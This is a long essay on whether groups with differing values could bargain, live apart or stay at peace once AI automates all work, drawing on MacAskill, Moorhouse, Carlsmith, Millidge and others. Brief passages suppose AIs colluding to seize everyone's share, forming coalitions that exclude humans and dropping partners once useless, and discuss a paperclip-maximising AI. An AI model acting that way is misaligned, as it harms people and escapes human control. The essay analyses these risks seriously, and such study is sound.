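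The gains could be much larger between whole civilisations. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want a future of free, prosperous lives much like the best lives today, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach. Both would get a future they consider close to the best possible, because the majority has little use for more than one galaxy.

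Groups whose values level off can therefore be largely satisfied with few resources. If there were 10,000 units to divide, the group in the table's first row would get 91 per cent of the most value it could ever have from 100 of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that it is worth setting aside a small share of resources for views like this. But a group needs some power to be included in the bargain, and they warn that trade would achieve much less if a few people held all the power. A majority could also vote to ban things that it cares little about but a minority values highly.

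### When two groups have nothing to trade

Linear values make bargains harder, but two groups with linear values may still both gain by pooling their resources. Suppose one group wants as much bliss as possible, the other wants as much wisdom as possible, and each has 50 units of resources. Together they could create people who are both blissful and wise. If each unit then yields 90 per cent as much bliss and 90 per cent as much wisdom as it would if spent on that goal alone, each group gets the equivalent of 90 units. Pooling benefits both groups here whenever each of these percentages is above 50.

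MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that many linear groups could both get what they want from the same resources, because the most efficient way to produce what one group wants is likely to be very specific and of little use to the other. Groups that seem similar can find it even harder to cooperate. If two groups both care most about worship but believe in different gods, they may find nothing that serves both. Either could more easily reach a bargain with environmentalists, because environmentalists want different things from the same world.

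Differences in patience also create trades. Suppose one group wants to help people alive now, and values a unit in fifty years half as much as a unit today. Another group does not mind when it gets its resources. The patient group can give the impatient group 10 units now in return for 15 in fifty years. The patient group gains 5 units, and the impatient group gets resources it values at 10 for resources it values at 7.5. Two patient, linear groups that want the same resources for incompatible purposes cannot make this kind of trade. Trade between patient and impatient groups would also tend to leave the patient ones with most of the later resources, so the groups that own the most in the long run could have the least to gain from trading with each other.

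Goldstein and Salib reply that specialisation and invention enlarge the total. This shows that even patient groups with linear values could have something to trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not entirely deny this, since they call mutual gains unlikely rather than impossible.

But the reply doesn't show that trading would be better than fighting. Suppose using 10 units of resources for research would make every remaining unit yield 20 per cent more. If two groups divide 100 units equally and each put 5 into the research, each ends up with the equivalent of 54. A group that wins all 100 units in a war can do the same research alone and end up with 108, so an even chance of winning is also worth 54. Invention is a reason for peace only if the loser would have contributed something the winner cannot replace, or if fighting would cause a damaging delay.

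### How small differences in values can grow

People who disagree about the ideal world often agree about how to improve this one. Rob Wiblin says in the 80,000 Hours interview with Duvenaud that people of different religions and of none tend to want better health and education next, but that their views of what is optimal might diverge radically as they become more able to bring it about.

Differences in values may matter more when resources are abundant. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that health and wealth are useful for almost any aim. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want would both like to cure migraine. With far better technology, the first might create minds in constant bliss with hardly any desires, which the second might regard as nearly worthless.

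In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how two standards can agree about ordinary options but disagree completely about extreme ones. Among the cakes in a bakery, the sweeter ones may well taste better, but the sweetest thing a baker could make is a block of sugar. Similarly, if one group rearranged the whole world to suit its values, a group with only slightly different values might think the result no better than a random arrangement of matter. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness and minimise suffering, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But at the extreme, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty.

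Some writers on AI safety use this reasoning to argue that an AI with slightly wrong values would be a disaster. Their standard example is an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. Carlsmith asks why the argument wouldn't also apply between people, so that each person would see the next as a paperclip maximiser. He does not accept that conclusion, because he thinks a great many people would do much better than paperclips with that much power, and he calls the general argument far from airtight. Taken to its limit, it would mean that people couldn't trust even their own future selves, because reading a book might change their values a little.

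A commenter in *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a LessWrong discussion of Carlsmith's essay, imagines people who each want lots of tasty food and do not care whether anyone else starves. None would want another in charge, but they could all agree to build an AI that feeds everyone. The commenter concludes that people sometimes need their values to be included, not to be in control. This works for food because each person can eat only so much, but it would not work if each person wanted as much food as possible.

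Another commenter points out that population growth also fills the world with people who have different values, yet it probably makes those already here better off. But the argument relies on newcomers inventing, specialising and trading, and those without property would do very little of this under full automation.

Carlsmith's worry is also mainly about one group controlling everything. If two groups divide the world, each can still pursue its ideal in its own half. A group with linear values might think the other half is wasted, but if it regards what happens there as worthless rather than bad, this is no worse for it than the even division of 100 units above.

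### Objecting to how other people live

Often it does not. People object to the way others treat their children and animals, and some may come to object to the way others treat digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulated people that might be able to suffer. Dividing the world does not settle these objections, because the offending conduct continues in the other half. (Groups may choose to live apart, but someone who thinks a practice cruel usually thinks it cruel at any distance.)

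Wealth can make this kind of conflict worse, because a richer neighbour can do more of what a group hates. Suppose the earlier group, whose value is the square root of the units it holds, also counts each unit its neighbour owns as a loss of 0.1 because the neighbour uses its resources to run factory farms. With 100 units to divide, the group would now rather fight than accept half if its chance of winning were above 60 per cent, compared with 71 per cent if it didn't mind the farms. With 10,000 units, a 52 per cent chance would be enough, because the number of animals in the neighbour's farms grows a hundredfold while the value the group gets from its own units grows only tenfold.

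Moral trade could settle some of these disputes cheaply. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if most people care little about the welfare of digital minds, and improving it costs little, the minority who do care could bargain for large improvements. The factory farmers might similarly accept a modest payment to produce meat another way. A payment is much less likely to work if the practice is sacred to one side. Parents who believe that their children will be damned if they leave the faith will not agree to raise them outside it for any payment.

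In his next essay, *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith uses "meddling preferences" for desires about what other people do within their own sphere, such as their homes or property. Liberal societies usually expect people not to act on these desires. He imagines a community of kind, law-abiding people who like paperclips and fill their garages with boxes of them. A liberal would leave them alone, just as she would stamp collectors, Mormons and people who watch bad television.

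Carlsmith does not think everything inside a boundary is private. Parents may not abuse their children at home, and he thinks people should likewise not be allowed to torment digital minds on a home computer. In his account, the usual reason that can justify crossing a boundary is that someone inside it is violating someone else's. This distinguishes cruelty from waste, but it does not help two groups that disagree about who can be a victim. If only one group believes that a program can suffer, it sees torture in what the other considers a hobby. Carlsmith acknowledges that liberalism is not neutral between all values and has to decide where the boundaries are.

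### Threats

Caring about how others behave also lets them extort you. Someone who does not care about animals could threaten to mistreat thousands of them unless an animal lover hands over his land. Both sides of a moral trade think the world has improved, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the animal lover will probably think the world is worse than if the other person had never existed, whether or not he gives up his land.

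If people carry out even a few threats, the harm could outweigh the gains from trade. Suppose a group thinks that a unit of resources spent on cruelty does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. If 1 per cent of the world's resources went into carrying out threats, the harm would more than cancel the good done by the other 99 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if such threats can be prevented, compromise could bring most views close to their best outcome, though probably not the linear views. They also worry that people with better values would be less willing to make threats, and so would lose resources to people with worse values.

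They have not studied threats closely, and there is little public research on them, partly because writing about threats can give people ideas. It is also unclear whether groups could agree on a law against them. Technology that makes promises more reliable could make trade easier, but it might also make an extortionist's threats more believable. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether blackmail would still be a problem if there were moral truths that AI could help everyone find. A co-author replied that it could be, because many people still might not act on them.

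### An acre for ten people

Some groups may come to object to ordinary human life because it uses too many resources. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud imagines people living comfortably on an acre of land long after machines have taken over all the work. Nobody minds at first, but the automated economy keeps doubling until land or energy becomes scarce. The same acre could then support millions of artificial beings, who might seem more sympathetic than the humans and morally superior to them, so keeping ten or a hundred people there begins to look "criminally decadent".

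Even if every AI obeys its owner, people who want as much well-being as possible could argue for replacing existing people with something that produces pleasure more efficiently. Carlsmith notes that utilitarians with enough power would, at least in theory, do this.

Wiblin objects that the Earth is a tiny part of the universe, so machines could expand into space instead, and that by the time land ran short there would surely be an agreement to leave people some of it. Duvenaud asks who would make that agreement. He says a unified government might protect a forest for the monkeys living next to a growing city, but if the city grows piecemeal, someone living next to the forest will always want a little more room. He adds that societies already do something similar when property taxes push older people out of houses that have become too large for them.

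Wiblin's objection depends partly on how a group values additional resources. If an acre could support a million happy artificial beings, someone with linear values thinks leaving it to ten people means forgoing nearly a million happy lives, however many other acres there are. But abundance gives even this person a reason for restraint. A group with a million acres that seized one more would lose on average if doing so carried more than a one in a million chance of losing everything. So a very rich group should be reluctant to break a settlement for a small gain, as long as someone else is strong enough to punish it.

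Some people would welcome the replacement. *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future must have recognisably human values, with the view that a great future must be radically different from humanity today. Dan Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor" is one version of the second view. Both sides want to avoid an obvious catastrophe from AGI. The thread raises the possibility of a compromise in which one side keeps the Earth and the other settles the rest of the universe, but this would work only if neither minded too much what the other was doing.

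### Leaving the paperclip makers alone

Carlsmith himself argues that people should give others' wishes some weight simply because others have them. He calls this niceness. It means not killing or robbing those with different aims, and helping them on their own terms when that requires little sacrifice. It does not require adopting their aims, or tolerating those who want to own slaves.

Carlsmith tests this by imagining that the people who like paperclips grow rich. They work hard, trade fairly, break no laws and eventually own most of the resources of the future. Everyone else keeps a secure home, with far more land than people have today, but nearly everything beyond that becomes paperclips. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but very different from a group killing its neighbours and taking what they own. People may compete with the paperclip makers for unclaimed resources,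 but they may not use the kind of violence that would be justified against an invader. He warns that the more differences in values people accept as grounds for violence, the more they are asking either for violence or for everyone to have the same values.

Restraint also has practical benefits, such as saving resources that groups would otherwise waste on conflict. Tolerant societies attract talented people, and Carlsmith's example is the European scientists who worked on the American atomic bomb rather than for the Nazis. A fully automated society would not need to attract scientists. Carlsmith accepts that many of the practical benefits depend on the parties having broadly comparable power. He suggests that only hard power and ethics make a boundary hold, so a group without hard power would have to rely on its neighbours' ethics.

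## Could communities with different values live under separate rules?

Groups that cannot agree on how to live could try living apart. Each would have its own territory and make its own laws, and anyone who disliked those laws could move elsewhere. A strict religious town and a town that permits almost everything could coexist without settling which was right, as long as they left each other alone and let residents leave.

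### Islands with and without a government

The best-known version of this idea comes at the end of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick thinks people differ too much for any single community to be ideal for everyone. He instead proposes what *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) calls a meta-utopia, in which a minimal state protects people's rights and they form whatever voluntary communities they like. One could be communist and another puritan, as long as their members had chosen to join.

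Chandran Kukathas wants even less government. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he compares a free society to a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration, where no central authority is responsible for making each island just. People may leave, but their community does not have to make leaving easy. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, Kukathas thinks even a minimal state would protect Nozick's framework poorly, because its taxes could ruin communities that produce little surplus and because, once it protected the right to leave, it would have to decide what that right required.

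The blogger Scott Alexander's "Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism" (2014) imagines like-minded people settling empty islands under a central body called UniGov. UniGov stops the islands from attacking or polluting each other, and makes sure that children learn about the other islands and that anyone can leave. Goldstein and Salib imagine a similar arrangement in space, where some planets would mostly govern themselves under layers of federal rules. Layers that covered more planets would have less demanding rules.

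In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) expect communities' rules to affect outsiders. A religious baker may refuse to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and environmentalists lobby for laws that bind everyone. Leibo and colleagues compare society to a patchwork quilt, in which courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise hold together groups that do not share values. People may obey a rule they dislike because they accept the procedure behind it, fear punishment, benefit from the system as a whole, or have always obeyed it. This requires less agreement than Rawls sought, since he hoped each group would come to support the basic rules for moral reasons.

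Leibo and colleagues write mainly about how AI systems should behave in different communities, and do not discuss full automation. But part of their explanation depends on groups needing each other, which gives the groups practical reasons to compromise. They also warn against letting any group become dominant enough to threaten the rest. If machines ended groups' need for each other, people might still accept court rulings and fear punishment. Habit would probably help least, because people would have no habits suited to the new situation.

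### What would change for small communities

Small communities today depend heavily on outsiders. The Hutterites, a Christian group in western Canada and the northern United States, own everything in common and farm in colonies that rarely have many more than 150 people. A colony can grow most of its own food, but it sells grain and pigs, and buys tractors and hospital care. With enough land, energy and AI, a colony could run its own hospital and build its own tractors. Groups far too small to run a country could become nearly independent, and people would have many more communities to choose from.

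The colony's neighbours now buy its pigs, much as Hindus in medieval Indian ports relied on Muslim shipping. If the neighbours no longer needed that trade, they would also lose a reason to want the colony there. Living apart would give the two sides fewer things to quarrel about, but they would also lose less by quarrelling. They would still share rivers and air. Thousand Nations' *The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009), a blog post sympathetic to Nozick, accepts that real communities would impinge on each other and would need some way to settle disputes.

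Full automation would make it easier in one way to leave a community. A woman who leaves a strict sect at 30 with little schooling may struggle to find a job today. Under full automation she would not need a job, but she would need an income that she could take with her. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that several men expelled from a Hutterite colony in Manitoba after joining another church had no right to a share of the colony's property. Those men could look for work, but under full automation people in their position could not support themselves without an income from outside the colony.

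People with neither property nor useful work might also have trouble finding a community that would take them. Nozick first presents his idea as a thought experiment in which anyone can create a community by imagining it, and its members can leave for communities they imagine themselves. A community keeps people only if no other would offer them more, and it has no reason to offer a newcomer more than she adds. A Thousand Nations describes the result as a competitive market for association that eliminates free-riders, and people without property or useful work would look very much like free-riders.

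Suppose 100 people share an income of 1,000 units a year from their land and machines, so each gets 10. Today a newcomer whose work produced 12 units would raise everyone's share slightly. Under full automation her work would add nothing, and sharing with her would lower each share to 9.9. A hundred such newcomers would halve it. If each brought 10 units a year of her own, nobody would lose. Some communities would welcome people without property anyway, because they wanted converts or company. For anyone else, the right to leave a community would be worth little unless they owned something they could take with them.

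### Who would make sure that people could leave?

A community that wanted to keep its members could guard its borders or take the property of anyone who left. A stronger power would have to stop it. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) proposes a democratic world federation that would protect people's freedom to move and give dissatisfied groups a way to found new communities. But a federation strong enough to make a well-armed community release its members might also be strong enough to rule every community. Kukathas is right to worry about this, but under his own solution, a person whose community won't let her leave has no outside authority to turn to for help.

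Communities could also keep people from leaving without guarding the border. In a part of Ramsahoye's article, Aaron Aggarwal writes that the defences that protect a culture also trap the people in it. If a community filters outside news to stop a more aggressive culture from spreading, its members don't hear about other ways to live. Aggarwal thinks it is an open question whether communities could block manipulation while letting honest criticism through. Ramsahoye adds that a state might eventually design people who would never want to leave, in which case an open border would not make them freer.

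Children do not choose where they grow up. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* points out that Nozick's framework would allow highly illiberal communities. Nozick himself thought that children must somehow learn what alternatives exist, but he saw that parents might think it essential to keep them from learning this. The US Supreme Court faced this problem in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). It let parents from the Amish, a Christian group that avoids much modern technology, take their children out of school after the eighth grade, usually at about 14. Justice William Douglas objected that nobody had asked most of the children what they wanted.

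The philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in 2002 that the people with the most reason to leave a community are often the least able to do so. Girls in strongly patriarchal groups tend to get less education than boys and marry young, and may never seriously consider another life. UniGov's lessons about the other islands would help a little, but a child who knows about other places can still believe that everyone there is damned.

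Full automation could make this worse. Many Amish men now work in factories or on building sites with non-Amish people, and their families sell furniture and food to outsiders. A community that automation made self-sufficient would not need these contacts, so its children might meet hardly anyone who lived differently. An AI tutor could teach them about the rest of the world, or it could spend years answering every doubt the way their parents wanted.

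### What goes on behind the border

Most people who favour separate communities would still forbid some things everywhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick held in his later work that a society may use force only to uphold an "ethics of respect", which consists of rights against certain kinds of treatment. Kukathas would tolerate more. He accepts that some communities would treat their members badly, but thinks an authority powerful enough to correct them could impose its own mistakes on everyone.

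His argument is most persuasive when the victims can leave. Animals cannot, and a digital mind could leave only if someone copied it to another computer and paid to run it there. If a community created minds that could suffer and kept them on its own machines, the right to leave would not help them. Outsiders who cared would have to choose between breaking the rule against interference and letting the suffering continue. In space, they might be unable to intervene at all. A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025) worries that if distant settlements are easy to defend, nobody could ever overthrow a cruel regime in one of them.

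Privacy also makes it easier to build weapons. In the early 1990s the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve gas sarin at its compound near Mount Fuji. The police were slow to investigate, partly because the law gave religious organisations strong protection. In March 1995 Aum members released the gas on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Aum had to recruit trained chemists, and the gas they produced for the attack was impure. A community with capable AI and an automated laboratory might not need chemists and might make fewer mistakes.

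The obvious precaution against secret weapons is to inspect every community's laboratories and computers. Some would find even that intolerably intrusive, and inspectors could steal secrets or search for things unrelated to weapons. But if a weapon made in one hidden laboratory could kill millions, the separate communities Kukathas describes would be too dangerous without some inspection, even if most of them behaved well.

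### Who would get the land?

Ramsahoye notes that existing states already own nearly all the land on Earth, whereas Alexander's settlers find empty islands. People with different values also live mixed together, so giving each group its own territory would mean moving many of them. When Britain divided India along religious lines in 1947, about 15 million people left their homes, and estimates of the deaths range from a few hundred thousand to 2 million. A slow and voluntary move would be much less dangerous, especially if people no longer had jobs to tie them to a place. Even so, equal areas of land could be unequal shares, since one group might get a sunny plain with copper under it and another a bog.

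Space is the closest thing to Alexander's empty islands. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory there, but it does not clearly settle who owns resources mined in space, and American law has let companies keep what they mine since 2015. MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that the rule in practice will be "seizers keepers", under which the first country or company to grab resources holds them indefinitely. He and Moorhouse therefore mention alternatives, without endorsing them: owning space collectively, banning its development, or giving an equal share to every present and future person.

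Goldstein and Salib think the worry that early owners will stay dominant repeats Marx's mistake. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. If owners can sell their claims, resources end up with whoever values them most, regardless of who had them first. An owner who hoards a resource while waiting for a better price risks someone inventing a substitute. Goldstein and Salib expect collective ownership to weaken people's incentive to use resources well. Dividing space into billions of tiny shares would make deals expensive and let a few holdouts block a project. They prefer clear, medium-sized claims, even if these go to whoever arrives first.

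Tradable claims would probably put resources to better use, but MacAskill is worried about who ends up rich and powerful, and trade does not resolve that concern. Suppose a company claims an asteroid worth 1 unit to itself and 3 to a religious community that wants to live there. The community can buy it for 2, and both gain. But the company has been paid for getting there first, and a community with nothing to offer would never get the asteroid, however much it wanted it.

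The comparison with Standard Oil is also less reassuring than it looks. The company lost its dominance partly because a much stronger government broke it up in 1911. A company or country that controlled most of the energy in the solar system might be stronger than any government that tried to break it up. It would also face less competition from substitutes, because inventors can find alternatives to oil but not to energy itself. If its owners wanted as much of the universe as possible, they might never sell anything that helped them expand.

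Governments could instead auction medium-sized claims and give everyone an equal share of the proceeds. This would avoid the two problems Goldstein and Salib see in the alternatives, since each claim would have one owner and nobody could hold up a project by refusing to sell a tiny plot. It would also remove much of the reason to race. Getting the countries with the best rockets to agree would be the harder part.

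### Neighbours who keep growing

However fair the first division was, some communities would want more, and they could seek it without force. Even in a liberal country, a peaceful group's growth can lead its neighbours to limit its rights, as happened to the Hutterites in Alberta, Canada. Hutterites are pacifists who have traditionally had large families, and when a colony grows too big, half of its people leave to start another on land it has bought. Neighbours disliked losing farmland to them, and in 1942 the province banned land sales to Hutterites. From 1947, new colonies had to be at least 40 miles from existing ones and could have no more than 6,400 acres. Alberta kept restrictions of this kind until 1973.

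In a talk, Carlsmith asks whether good values would survive competition with groups that care more about power. Sometimes all sides would do better by competing less. For example, groups racing to settle space might each waste resources on speed when all would prefer to go more slowly. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about this case because everyone would gain from an agreement.

He is more worried about groups that want growth for its own sake, which he calls "locusts", though he came to regret the word. After reaching a new galaxy, such a group might burn most of it to get to the next galaxy 1 per cent faster. It would see no benefit in an agreement to slow down, because it does not want the galaxy for anything else.

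One hopeful reply is that a group with good values can do whatever works for its rivals and then use what it gains for better purposes. Carlsmith calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, a term he takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Suppose two communities start out equal. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other spends more on its members' happiness and grows by 8 per cent. After a century the second has 14 per cent of their combined resources, and after two centuries about 2.5 per cent. If the second community cared enough about the distant future, it could instead reinvest everything now and enjoy the results later.

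But Carlsmith lists several reasons why a good community might not be able to copy its rivals. It may refuse to lie or steal, and it may have fragile human beings to protect. It may stop to think before doing something that could cause great suffering, while a less careful rival goes ahead. And it could hardly copy the locusts' strategy of burning whole galaxies, because it would have nothing left for anything better.

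A small share could still be enough. The slower community in the example is about 2,200 times richer after a century than when it started, and its members might not care that their neighbours are richer still. But they would have reason to care if those neighbours could take what they have. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defenders will have the advantage in space, because attackers would have to send forces over enormous distances. If that estimate is right, ignoring the locusts might lose only about a fifth of the future's value on average. But the commenter adds that the most efficient structures in space may be large, easy targets. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about space warfare, and communities on Earth would not have the protection of distance.

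Groups could also forbid anyone from creating a locust-like community, or limit how fast communities may grow. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need some such limits, but finds them frightening. An authority able to enforce them everywhere could become totalitarian, or stop people from learning and trying new things. Ramsahoye suggests that expansionist cultures might accept limits in return for a secure territory of their own, though they could pretend to accept them until they were strong enough to break out.

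### Could competition keep many ways of life going?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) is more hopeful about competition. In a workshop talk, he doubted that many competing AIs would all turn into identical power-seekers. He gave the example of plankton, which compete fiercely for sunlight in a largely uniform ocean but still include a great many species. An organism has limited energy, so it cannot be the best at everything, and each new species creates opportunities for others. When one species becomes very common, others evolve to exploit or resist it, which reduces its advantage. Millidge compared this to people banding together against someone who tries to take over.

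Millidge also thinks competition produced the values people fear it would destroy. A group whose members help each other can beat individuals who fight alone, so evolution favoured affection, friendship and anger at cheats. Societies later developed ideas such as duty and justice that helped larger numbers of people cooperate. He counts liberalism among these inventions, and says liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

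Competition can preserve variety, as it does among plankton, without guaranteeing that any particular species survives. Most species that have ever lived are extinct. Similarly, a world of competing communities could remain very diverse after every community that valued human beings had disappeared.

Critics of the talk similarly objected that machines could have coalitions, reputations and even something like affection for each other without extending any of it to people. A world of only corporations would still have contracts and trust, but they would matter to nobody. Critics also distinguished friendship from cooperation that lasts only while it is useful. An AI clever enough to notice that a partner was no longer useful could drop the partner at once. People have mostly been fair to others of similar power, but have treated weaker animals much worse.

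Millidge says cooperation wins only when groups have roughly equal power, can both gain from dealing with each other, and meet repeatedly and remember how they were treated. AI could improve memory and make cheating easier to detect. But self-sufficient communities would have less to gain from each other, and the fastest-growing ones would soon become more powerful than the rest.

Millidge also explains why no empire has taken over the world. A pharaoh who wanted more land had to send a general, who might make himself pharaoh, and then appoint officials, who might keep the taxes. An AI could send copies of itself and stay in constant contact with them. Millidge thinks this could lead to cooperation on a much larger scale, and perhaps eventually to a single mind that includes all the others. Communities that wanted to be left alone would also lose one of their main protections against conquest,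 the risk that a conqueror's subordinates will be disloyal.

His best reason for hope is that the strongest community may still be weaker than all the others combined. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* similarly argues that someone who is only a small part of a system has an interest in upholding its rules. Suppose there are ten equal communities, and one grows by 10 per cent a year while the other nine grow by 8 per cent. The faster-growing community would take about 120 years to become larger than the other nine combined. If it doubled every year and they doubled every two years, it would take a little over six years. The nine would have to unite against it before then.

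## Can shared ownership replace shared work as a reason for peace?

The nine slower communities in that race would have less to fear from the tenth if they owned part of it. Its growth would make them richer too, and it could leave them behind only by cheating its own shareholders. People who no longer need each other's work might still want each other's property to keep its value. Someone who owns part of a neighbour's power station loses money if a mob burns it down, even if he dislikes the neighbour's religion.

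But a share gives its owner less control than a job does. A nurse can stop working, whereas a shareholder depends on directors and courts to honour his claim, and if they refuse, he needs someone stronger to make them. This dependence remains whether a country spreads the ownership of AI and other capital among its citizens, taxes AI income and pays it out to them, or lets hostile groups buy parts of each other's assets.

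### Who would own the AI?

Goldstein and Salib describe four patterns of AI ownership and think democratic politics might work very differently in each. The table adds whom the government would depend on for revenue and who could take other people's share.

| Who owns the AI | Whom the government needs for revenue | Who could take everyone else's share |
|---|---|---|
| The government, which has one dominant system | Nobody | Whoever controls the government |
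| A few companies that compete fiercely | The companies' owners | The government, or the companies if they joined forces |
| Nearly everyone, because many cheap models can do most valuable work | Most citizens | Whoever could seize the land, energy and computers that the models need |
| The AIs themselves, which sell their work to buy energy and computing power | The AIs | The AIs, if they acted together |

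Goldstein and Salib argue that tax policy partly determines which pattern a country gets. If the government redistributes enough income, ordinary people can buy their own AI, and the state comes to depend on many taxpayers instead of a few. This works only if the payments are larger than people's living costs, so that they have money left to buy AI.

An economy with many cheap models looks best for ordinary people, but owning a model might not earn them much. If anyone can run a good one, nobody will pay much more for its work than the cost of electricity and computing power. Most of the income would go to the owners of whatever was still scarce, such as land, power stations and chip factories. A country that wanted its citizens to live on what they owned would therefore have to spread ownership of those things too.

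### Shares for everyone

If the citizens of a country of 10 million people owned equal shares of its automated industry, a riot that burned down a warehouse worth 100 million dollars would cost each of them only 10 dollars, which is too little to make a rioter stop. Broad ownership would have to keep the peace mainly by changing what people vote for, because a civil war or a long campaign of sabotage could cost every voter a great deal.

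Broad ownership is also hard to maintain. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own roughly nine tenths of all shares, and the poorer half own about 1 per cent. In 1992 the Russian government began to give nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Prices were rising so fast that many people quickly sold their vouchers for very little, and by the late 1990s a few businessmen controlled many of the country's most valuable companies. A government could forbid people to sell their shares, but the shares would then be much closer to a right to a dividend.

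Equal shares would not protect a minority if the state turned against it, and the register of shareholders would show the government what each person held. In April 1938 the German government ordered Jews with more than 5,000 marks of property to register it. By the end of that year it was forcing them to sell their businesses and had taken control of their shares.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a share of its oil wealth since 1982. Voters amended the constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, whose capital the government may invest but not spend. The state uses some of the fund's earnings to pay nearly every resident, including children, an equal yearly dividend. Jay Hammond, the governor who championed the dividend, wanted residents to have a personal reason to defend the fund against politicians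 and lobbies who might spend it.

For a long time, Alaskans defended the payments from their state's fund effectively. In an advisory vote in 1999, 83 per cent of voters rejected a plan to spend part of the fund's earnings on public services. The state had originally planned to pay long-standing residents more than newcomers. Newcomers got equal treatment because the US Supreme Court, a court outside Alaska, could overrule existing residents, and it struck down the plan in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982).

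Alaska's dividend was easier to cut than the fund. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, which fell from roughly $2,000 to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the following year that legislators had to approve the dividend annually, like other spending. Mike Dunleavy won the next election for governor after promising full dividends, but the legislature has usually approved less than the formula in state law would give. In 2025 the fund still had over $80 billion, but the dividend was $1,000, the same as in 1982, when that sum bought more than three times as much.

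Alaska's constitution protected the fund's capital, but the dividend depended on legislators who also had to pay for schools and police. People with no other income would presumably fight much harder for their dividend than Alaskans did. But a majority that disliked them could, if it gained power, remove them from the list of recipients without touching the fund.

### What fifty dollars of shares did to Israeli voters

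Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, tested whether owning financial assets changes how people see a conflict. About six weeks before Israel's March 2015 election, they randomly chose 1,036 of 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters to be offered assets worth about $50 or $100, and the other 309 served as a control group. Most of the assets tracked an Israeli or Palestinian bank stock, telephone company stock or share index, but some people got vouchers to invest. Each week, participants could trade up to a tenth of their holdings. They lost that tenth if they didn't enter a decision, though choosing not to trade counted as one.

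The researchers asked about politics in separate surveys so that participants would not guess the study's purpose. When they later asked what researchers could learn from the study, only one participant mentioned the election.

| Vote in 2015 | Control group | Offered assets |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing parties, which favoured restarting peace talks | 24.8% | 30.9% |
| Right-wing parties, which were sceptical of peace talks | 35.8% | 31.2% |

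The second column includes the roughly one-fifth of people who never took up the offer, so the effect on those who did was probably somewhat larger. The fall in the right-wing vote is less certain than the rise in the left-wing vote. After adjusting for other differences between voters, a gap that large in the right-wing vote would appear about 7 per cent of the time even if the assets had no effect.

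People did not change their votes to protect their investment. Among those offered assets, the third who had to sell before the election were affected at least as strongly as the rest, and offering $100 had little more effect than offering $50. People offered assets became more willing to accept specific concessions, such as dividing Jerusalem, and expected a peace agreement to do more for Israel's economy, but not for their own finances. A year later, Jha and Shayo reached 943 of the original participants, and those who had been offered assets were still about 5 percentage points more likely to favour the left.

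Palestinian and Israeli assets had similar effects, although Jha and Shayo had expected the Palestinian ones to have a larger effect because they gave Israelis a stake in the other side's prosperity. People with Palestinian assets were much more likely to name peaceful relations as the main influence on the assets' value, but fewer people accepted these assets, and those who did paid less attention to them. Israeli shares also performed better during the study, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

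This is encouraging for broad ownership, because small shareholdings in people's own country were enough to change some votes. But the experiment seems to have worked by making people notice that conflict was bad for the economy. If full automation made conquest profitable, people who followed share prices might notice that instead. For example, a mining company's shares could rise after the army captured a copper field. The experiment included no Palestinians. It also did not measurably change the votes of Jewish settlers in the West Bank or of very religious voters, although religious participants became more open to concessions.

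### Owning part of a rival

Owning shares in their own country's assets gives citizens no reason to respect foreigners' property. If their army captured a neighbour's copper, their dividends could go up. Cross-holdings, in which each group owns part of the other's assets, are meant to solve this.

Cross-holdings discourage destruction more than conquest. Imagine two groups, each with machines that earn 100 units a year in total, and each group owns 40 per cent of the other's machines. If one group bombs half of the other's machines, it loses 20 units of its own income. But if it captures them all intact, its income rises from 100 to 200, as it would have without cross-holdings. It gains the 60 units the other group used to keep, and it stops paying the 40 units it owed on its own machines.

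Either group could also confiscate the other's holdings without a war. While the two economies are equal, neither group gains by this, because the other can do the same. But if the first group's economy grows until its machines earn 1,000 units a year while the second's still earn 100, the first owes the second 400 units a year and receives 40. If both stop paying, the first is 360 units a year better off. Cross-holdings therefore give the least protection when one side pulls ahead, which is when the other side most needs it.

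Two groups could keep their holdings in a third country that neither can invade. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 even though it had roughly $300 billion of its reserves in countries that then froze them. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said afterwards that nobody had predicted the freeze. A stake can only restrain a government that expects to lose it by attacking. In 2023 Russia took control of the local businesses of Danone and Carlsberg, so each side ended up holding the other's assets in its own territory.

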